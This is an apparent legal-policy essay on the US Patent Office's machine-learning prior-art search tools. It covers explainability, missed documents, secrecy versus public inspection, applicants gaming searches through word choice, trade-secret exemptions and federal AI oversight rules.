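Deeks wants judges to demand explanations of algorithms and to decide case by case what form they should take. She thinks an agency that has relied heavily on a prediction may need to tell the court what data and type of model it used, how often the model errs, and possibly how it reached the result. She distinguishes explanations of a whole model from explanations of a single output. The Patent Office has published some information about its models as a whole, but this does not explain why a particular article ranked first. National Law Review reports that the models behind the office's automated search pilot were trained on patent texts, classifications, citations and human ratings of similarity, and that the office removed applicants' and inventors' names to avoid bias.

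A counterfactual, in which the user changes one input and sees whether the output changes, could help explain the match with the irrigation article. An examiner could delete the passage about the pressure sensor from the query and see whether the article fell down the list. Another option is a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the original. Deeks gives the example of a decision tree that mirrored a complex model of diabetes risk and let researchers see which factors mattered. Neither method requires access to the original model's internal workings, but a surrogate is only an approximation and may be wrong about the case in dispute.

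Deeks and Rai differ mostly in emphasis. Both think the right explanation depends on the setting, and Deeks accepts that explainability can be expensive and may reduce accuracy. But she expects judges to want explanations of individual results when an agency decides individual cases, as the Patent Office does, whereas Rai would usually accept the documents the software finds as sufficient explanation. Rai has the better argument when the applicant can read and dispute those documents.

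Deeks also describes a disagreement among other scholars. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr think agencies can generally satisfy existing law by showing that an algorithm works as intended and serves a justified objective. Danielle Citron worries that judges cannot properly review a decision if they cannot see the rules behind it. Even Coglianese and Lehr's less demanding standard requires evidence that the algorithm works, which the Patent Office had not yet gathered when GAO reported in 2025.

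### Documents that the search misses

Rai concludes that machine-learning search is often "self-validating (or self-invalidating)", because the parties can argue about whatever it finds. This is true of precision, since an examiner who opens an irrelevant document will notice, but not of recall. If the software ranks the best document 500th, the examiner will probably never open it. Examiners cannot check by hand what the software left out. Their search resources include approximately 100 million patent documents and more than 72,000 electronic journals, and they spend about 17 hours on all their work on an application (USPTO, 2024).

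The law makes this imbalance worse. An applicant can appeal a rejection, but has no reason to complain if the office misses a document and grants the patent. Competitors do have a reason, but in *Pregis v. Kappos* (2012) the Federal Circuit held that they cannot use the APA to challenge the office's reasons for a grant. A company accused of infringement can still argue in court that the patent is invalid, though it needs clear and convincing evidence. Rai covers this in a footnote, where she says that APA principles should apply to grants too, but given the case law she confines her analysis to rejections. The duty to give reasons therefore does little about wrongly granted patents, which her case for better search was meant to reduce.

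If courts followed Deeks and demanded more explanation, they would mostly do so in appeals from rejections. The office might respond by choosing a simpler tool that was easier to defend but found fewer relevant documents. Applicants would see the better explanations, but hardly anyone would notice that the searches were missing more documents.

When a competitor finds a document that an examiner missed, the examiner's search records can hold some trace of the error. Foley & Lardner's *Navigating IPR Discretionary Denial White Waters with Examiner Error* describes how challengers check these records for misspelled terms, missing classification codes and signs of haste. According to the USPTO's *New Artificial Intelligence Functionality in PE2E Search* (2022), the search history in each application's file shows when an examiner used Similarity Search. But that entry is likely to reveal less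 than a keyword query would, because a reader can spot a misspelled "polymer" in a query but can't tell from the entry why the software ranked an article so low. An explanation would be especially useful here, but the duties Rai describes do not provide one.

A search history also does not prove that the examiner considered a document. Under patent law, the office can refuse to review a patent if someone has already presented the same prior art to it. In *Siemens Mobility, Inc. v. Metrom Rail, LLC*, Vice Chief Judge Tierney (2025), writing for a Board panel, ruled that a document does not count as presented if it appears only in the examiner's search history. The examiner had typed an earlier patent's number into a query, but nothing reliably showed that they had looked at the patent itself. The panel still refused the review because that patent was substantially the same as one the examiner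 had considered. The case did not involve AI, but its reasoning would seem to cover documents that software lists and nobody opens.

Inter partes review has also become harder to obtain. The USPTO's list of leading Board decisions includes a 2025 refusal based on the patent owner's "settled expectations" and a case from the same year that went ahead because the office had apparently made a material error in examination. Foley & Lardner note that such errors have overcome objections even for patents 15 to 18 years old. A competitor can still get a patent reviewed again, but first has to find the missing document and decide that the patent is worth fighting.

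### When software does more than search

Rai's argument depends on a human examiner making the decision, and an examiner still did in the office's automated search pilot. Vorys' *First Step Toward AI-Driven Patent Examination* points out that applicants received a ranked list with no analysis of patentability. Software could also match each element of a claim to a passage in an earlier document, or draft the office action, which the office was considering in 2026.

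If software flags paragraph 12 of the irrigation article as describing a pressure sensor, the examiner and the applicant can still read the paragraph to check. But examiners may skip this step. Deeks discusses automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation too readily. Examiners under time pressure may be especially prone to it. An applicant will probably catch a false match, but if the software misses paragraph 12 and the examiner allows the claim, the applicant has no reason to point this out.

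Reasons drafted by software are harder to check because no single passage settles whether a skilled person would have combined two documents. A language model can probably write a plausible motive for combining many pairs that an engineer would never have put together. An examiner who thinks through the draft and agrees with it can adopt its reasons as the office's own. But if the examiner merely signs it, the office can't defend the rejection with the examiner's reasoning, and the defense depends mainly on the software's reliability. Deeks suggests that courts might then defer less to an agency that had bought an opaque model from a private company, since the judgment would reflect the company's expertise rather than the agency's.

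## Should the public be able to inspect the tool, and does the answer hold for other agencies?

In 2018 the Patent Office said that the public should be able to inspect the tool. On 13 September it published a request for information about using AI to improve patent search, a type of notice agencies use to survey the market before buying. Any product had to be transparent to the office "as well as to the general public", according to Nextgov's *Patent Office* (2018), and the office added: "Black box solutions will not be accepted." It wanted a small add-on to its existing search system. Companies had until 16 November to reply, after a two-week extension, and shortly before the deadline the office clarified that only companies in the United States could do so (USPTO 2018).

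The office had already stopped working with one supplier, perhaps over transparency. In July 2016 it hired the firm AI Patents to start developing an automated search system. The firm's software searched by concept and was trained partly on American and European examination reports. AI Patents did not get a follow-up contract, and it said that tensions over full transparency were a sticking point. Rai takes this account from slides by the computer scientist Ed Felten and gives only the firm's side, so it is weak evidence that transparency rules drive suppliers away. But it is consistent with how such firms advertise their proprietary algorithms and data that their rivals lack.

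### Who should see what

Rai thinks the office asked for the wrong kind of openness. An applicant would learn little from the source code without the trained model, but a competitor could learn a lot, and with the training data as well could presumably rebuild the product. Suppliers may also depend more on secrecy now, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014) made software harder to patent.

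Rai instead proposes giving different people different information. The agency should examine everything, including the supplier's code and training data. A judge can review the same material *in camera*, meaning privately and off the public record. The public should get data on how well the tool performs, which agencies should demand from suppliers and publish.

Private review by a judge is particularly useful when someone suspects an agency of applying its model inconsistently. Rai cites work by Joshua Kroll and colleagues on techniques that let an agency commit to a model in advance. In a simple version, the agency runs the model's file through a function that produces a short code, and publishes the code before using the model. Even a tiny change to the file would produce a different code, but nobody can reconstruct the model from the code. If an applicant later alleges that the office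 used a different model on their application, a judge can recompute the code, compare it with the published one, and have the office repeat the search. This would show whether the office had switched models, but not whether the model was any good.

### Audit scores and trade secrets

Rai's other reason for secrecy is to prevent gaming, which she illustrates with tax audits. The Internal Revenue Service gives tax returns a score, known as DIF, to decide which ones to audit. A taxpayer who knew the formula could adjust a return to keep its score below the audit threshold. In *Gillin v. IRS* (1992) and *Lamb v. IRS* (1994), courts let the agency keep information about the scores secret.

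Those cases arose under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request records from a federal agency, subject to exemptions. One exemption covers certain records compiled for law enforcement. The tax authority can use that exemption, but Rai concludes that the Patent Office cannot, because it is not an enforcement agency. The tax code also protects the tax authority's standards for selecting returns from disclosure, and the Patent Office has no equivalent protection for its search tools.

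The patent office might instead use the exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Rai suggests that if the office bought its software from a private company, the company's trade secrets would give the office a legal basis for withholding the details, and the risk of gaming would be a further reason for secrecy.

The Supreme Court made this route easier in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, decided in June 2019, a month before Rai's essay appeared. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamps. Lower courts had generally required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm before treating such information as confidential. The Court rejected that requirement and held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives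 it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A search company that guards its model could usually meet the first condition, and the office could meet the second by promising confidentiality in the contract. Since 2016, though, agencies have also had to show that they reasonably foresee harm from disclosure, which may bring back part of the old test.

The exemption fits Rai's purpose poorly. It protects suppliers' commercial interests, so it covers only information that the government obtained from outside. If the office built a tool itself, as it did with Sigma, it could not withhold the code as a supplier's secret, even though applicants could game that tool just as easily. The public could benefit from the same limit if the office tested a supplier's software on its own cases, because the office would have created the results itself and the supplier's trade secrets would probably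 not justify withholding them.

### Would secrecy stop gaming?

Gaming a search tool means writing an application so that the most damaging documents rank too low for the examiner to open them. This takes little inside knowledge, since an applicant could guess without seeing the model that adding an irrelevant word would weaken a match. In the three-document example of latent semantic analysis, a query containing only "gene" had a similarity of 1 to document 1 and 0 to document 3, which was about valves. If the applicant adds the word "valve", the query moves from (0.53, 0) to (0.53, 1), its similarity to document 1 falls to 0.47, and document 3 ranks first with 0.89.

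Seeing the model would still help an applicant hide relevant documents from the search. Suppose the applicant could describe the invention with either "gene" or "encode", again adding "valve" as padding. With "encode", the similarity to document 1 is 0.65, because the model gives that word more weight, so "gene" hides the document better. An applicant who had the model could test thousands of wordings automatically and keep the one that best hid the closest document. Without it, the applicant would have to guess, or practise on a commercial search tool and hope that the office's worked similarly. Secrecy therefore makes it harder to optimize the wording but does little to prevent ordinary obscure drafting.

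Applicants also face limits that do not depend on secrecy. They must disclose material prior art they know about, and a description full of irrelevant or vague terms can lead to a rejection for lack of clarity. But inventors may define their own terms, as the office noted in its 2018 request. This weakens the tax comparison, because falsifying a return to avoid an audit is illegal, while choosing an unusual word for a valve usually is not.

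The research on Sigma supports the view that word choice is the bigger problem. Rai relies on a 2018 working paper by Prithwiraj Choudhury, Evan Starr and Rajshree Agarwal, who ran an experiment in cooperation with the Patent Office. They asked business school students to find prior art and randomly assigned them either Sigma or traditional Boolean search. Students with a background in computer science found prior art more efficiently with Sigma. The others did better with Boolean search, although it returned more irrelevant documents, and the researchers suggested that these students were good at sifting through the results quickly.

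This result is surprising because the office's computer scientists had tried to make Sigma transparent. They had explained every component and let users adjust the controls, partly to win their trust. Yet students without technical training did better with the older method. The size of any effect on examiners is unknown, but the experiment gives reason to doubt that exposing a tool's workings makes it useful to everyone.

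In the published version, *Machine Learning and Human Capital Complementarities*, Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal (2020) focus instead on what happens when the software receives incomplete information, possibly because people have strategic reasons to leave things out. They combined the experiment with observational evidence from patent examination. When the input was incomplete, the software was biased towards prior art with similar text, and users who knew the field could help correct this. Their work suggests that expertise can help defend against gaming. An engineer who recognizes a valve described in other words can search for valves, whether or not the applicant has seen the model.

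Some gaming doesn't involve the search tool. Rai mentions companies that use public examination records to predict how strict each art unit will be, so that applicants can try to avoid the harsh ones. She rightly offers this as evidence that openness invites gaming, but these companies rely on openness about past decisions. Keeping the search model secret wouldn't stop them, and hiding the decisions would deprive researchers and competitors of the records they need to check the office's work.

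Ebrahim (2019), in *Automation and Predictive Analytics in Patent Prosecution*, starts from the same commercial tools but proposes a different remedy. He compares patent examination to a market in which the applicant knows more about the invention than the examiner does, and the examiner infers its merits from what the applicant submits. In his model, software that predicts outcomes changes the examiner's estimate of whether the invention deserves a patent, while software that only drafts applications or replies to rejections does not. Predictive software has this effect because applicants can use it to choose what to submit, and wealthier applicants gain most from it.

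Rai would withhold some of the office's information from applicants, while Ebrahim would give the office more information. He proposes a special AI unit in the office to assess applications and prior art that AI has generated, and he considers software that screens applications for formal defects a good first step. Both could be right, since an agency can improve its tools without publishing them. But Ebrahim thinks the system works more efficiently when both sides are better informed, which is hard to reconcile with withholding information from applicants. Another advantage of his approach is that it doesn't depend on a secret that might leak.

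Since then the office has shown applicants more of its tools' output, through its automated search pilot. IPWatchdog notes that participants could use the results to decide whether to ask for a delay in examination. They could also use them to learn what the software tends to miss, though the pilot offered few chances to do so. It would take up to 1,600 applications, according to IPWatchdog's report of October 2025, and an applicant cannot add new material to a description after filing it. If the office made these reports routine, a company that files hundreds of applications a year could gradually learn which wordings worked, but a small inventor could not. Engstrom and colleagues warned in 2020 that better-funded groups would be the ones to game government AI. Secrecy about the model could make that inequality worse, because only large applicants could afford to work out its behaviour from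 the results.

### What the office settled for

The office now licenses custom models from Google for More Like This Document and Similarity Search, according to USPTO's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Patent Search AI (PSAI)* (2026). Google trained them on experts' judgments of how similar pairs of patents are. The software compares passages from the documents as well as their classification codes, and shows examiners the most relevant excerpts. For example, the office says a keyword search for "virus" mixes computer viruses with biological ones, while the model should favour whichever kind the application is about.

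The office's approach is much closer to Rai's position than to the 2018 request. The public gets a general description of the system, and examiners get some explanation of each result, but the office has not released the trained models to the public. It takes a similar approach with DesignVision, its design search tool. Clarivate, a private information company, supplies the tool, and the office sends applicants the details of the examiner's query and the results, according to Crowell's *AI Innovation*.

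The office's bargaining position has changed too. In 2023 it again asked for commercial search products, this time in two stages. USPTO's *Patent-End-To-End SEARCH Artificial Intelligence RFI-PTAG* (2023) invited the most promising vendors to demonstrate how their tools worked and how they dealt with "model drift", a model's tendency to become less accurate as the data change. In June 2025 the office sought software that could compare prior art with claims and help write office actions. It would keep the rights to any data, models and source code that companies developed in response, and it wanted low-cost or free offers (USPTO, 2025). Suppliers might find those terms as discouraging as public disclosure. But owning the code would let the office fully inspect and change the tool, and Rai thinks every agency needs that access.

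According to the privacy assessment, the software makes searches faster and results more relevant, but GAO found in 2025 that the office had not assessed whether its AI tools led examiners to more appropriate prior art. Usage figures go to the software team and selected leaders. So the office has adopted the secrecy in Rai's proposal without publishing the performance results she wanted alongside it.

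Rai relies on the agency to inspect the tool on the public's behalf, but the Commerce Department's inspector general called for better oversight of the office's AI in an April 2025 report, *USPTO Should Improve Governance to Promote Effective Oversight of Its Artificial Intelligence*. That strengthens the case for fuller openness. Outsiders may also have more reason than the office to look for certain mistakes. When the software misses a document and the office grants an invalid patent, the mistake does the office little direct harm, but it directly harms the patent owner's competitors. With access to the software, competitors could test it on patents that courts had later invalidated and see how often the decisive document appeared near the top of its results.

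The office could run that test itself without disclosing the model. It could take several hundred such patents, enter each application as originally filed, exclude anything published too late to count, and record where the decisive document ranked. Publishing the share of these documents that ranked in, say, the top fifty would give the public a measure of recall and would help applicants very little in gaming the tool. Invalidated patents are an unusual sample, and the office would have to keep them out of the training data, but the result would be better than nothing. If the office refused to publish even that, Rai's argument against opening the tool to outsiders would be much weaker.

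### Search aids and decisions about people

At other agencies, Rai's argument applies most directly to tools whose output people can check without understanding the model. If a regulator's software finds a study of a chemical's toxicity, the manufacturer can read the study and dispute its methods. As with patents, this check works only for documents the software finds. The manufacturer has no reason to point out a damaging study that the search missed, and the people exposed to the chemical may not know the regulator is making a decision.

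A program that scores people is different because a disability claimant who receives a low score has no document to read and dispute. The claimant needs to know which facts the program used and how they affected the result. The teachers in Houston had this problem. Gaming may also be less of a worry in such cases, because a criminal record or years of medical history is harder to change than a word in a patent application. A government that wants to keep a benefits formula secret for fear of gaming should therefore have to explain what people could realistically manipulate.

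Many government tools fall between these two. Engstrom and colleagues describe Insight, software at the Social Security Administration that checks draft disability decisions for possible errors. An official can read the flagged passage and decide whether the software is right, much as an examiner can read a patent. But the claimant's income is at stake, and an official may trust an unflagged draft too much. Engstrom and colleagues also suggest that agencies have staff decide a random sample of cases without AI and compare the outcomes.

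Coglianese's 2020 report gives agencies a more general test. Machine learning is most suitable when the agency can state its goal precisely, has enough data, and can expect patterns in the data to hold for new cases. The agency should then ask whether the software would do better than its present staff. Patent search easily meets the second condition because it has millions of documents. The first is harder to meet because "similar to this application" is much easier to define than "would make this invention obvious". The third is in doubt because, as Rai worries, inventors may combine fields that used to be separate.

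Rai took a stricter view of secrecy when she turned to medicine. In *Accountability, Secrecy, and Innovation in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Software* (2020), she, Isha Sharma and Christina Silcox studied software that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients. Developers considered their training data and the details of their trained models central to their competitive advantage. Neither the Food and Drug Administration nor the hospitals buying the software were asking for these details, and it was not always clear that anyone was asking for rigorous evidence of performance. Rai and her coauthors wanted regulators and buyers to get more information, especially as the software moved into riskier uses. The 2019 essay also tied explanation to the stakes. The 2020 findings suggest that the main danger of trade secrecy is that regulators and buyers stop asking for information they are entitled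 to request.

Federal policy draws a similar line between high and low stakes. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It requires agencies to adopt minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI. Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on areas such as civil rights, safety or access to government services. Agencies must test these systems before using them. They must also provide human oversight and a way to appeal, and stop using a system that does not comply, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*.

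Software that recommended refusing disability benefits would probably meet the definition, but patent search software probably would not, because examiners base rejections on the documents it finds and their own reasoning. The definition is harder to apply when an examiner finds nothing and allows the application, since the empty search is then much of the basis for the decision. Even then, a patent's effect on competitors does not clearly match the listed interests.

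The memorandum's starting position on publishing code is more open than Rai's. Where practicable, agencies must release their AI code as open-source software, and they must share custom-developed code and models with other agencies. But they need not do so if intellectual property law or a contract forbids it, or if release would create an identifiable risk to the agency's mission. The intellectual property and contract exceptions could cover Google's models. The mission-risk exception could cover a tool that the office built itself and feared applicants would game, although this exception does not create a new exemption from FOIA. OMB notes that the memorandum gives the public no enforceable rights, so an applicant could not use it to demand the code.

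Agencies must also publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets them certify some uses of off-the-shelf commercial products collectively, but they must list every high-impact use separately. The Patent Office's search models are custom-made, so the exception for off-the-shelf products should not apply. The public can learn from an inventory that a search tool exists and what it is for. To judge whether the office should be allowed to keep the rest secret, people would also need to know how often the tool misses important documents.
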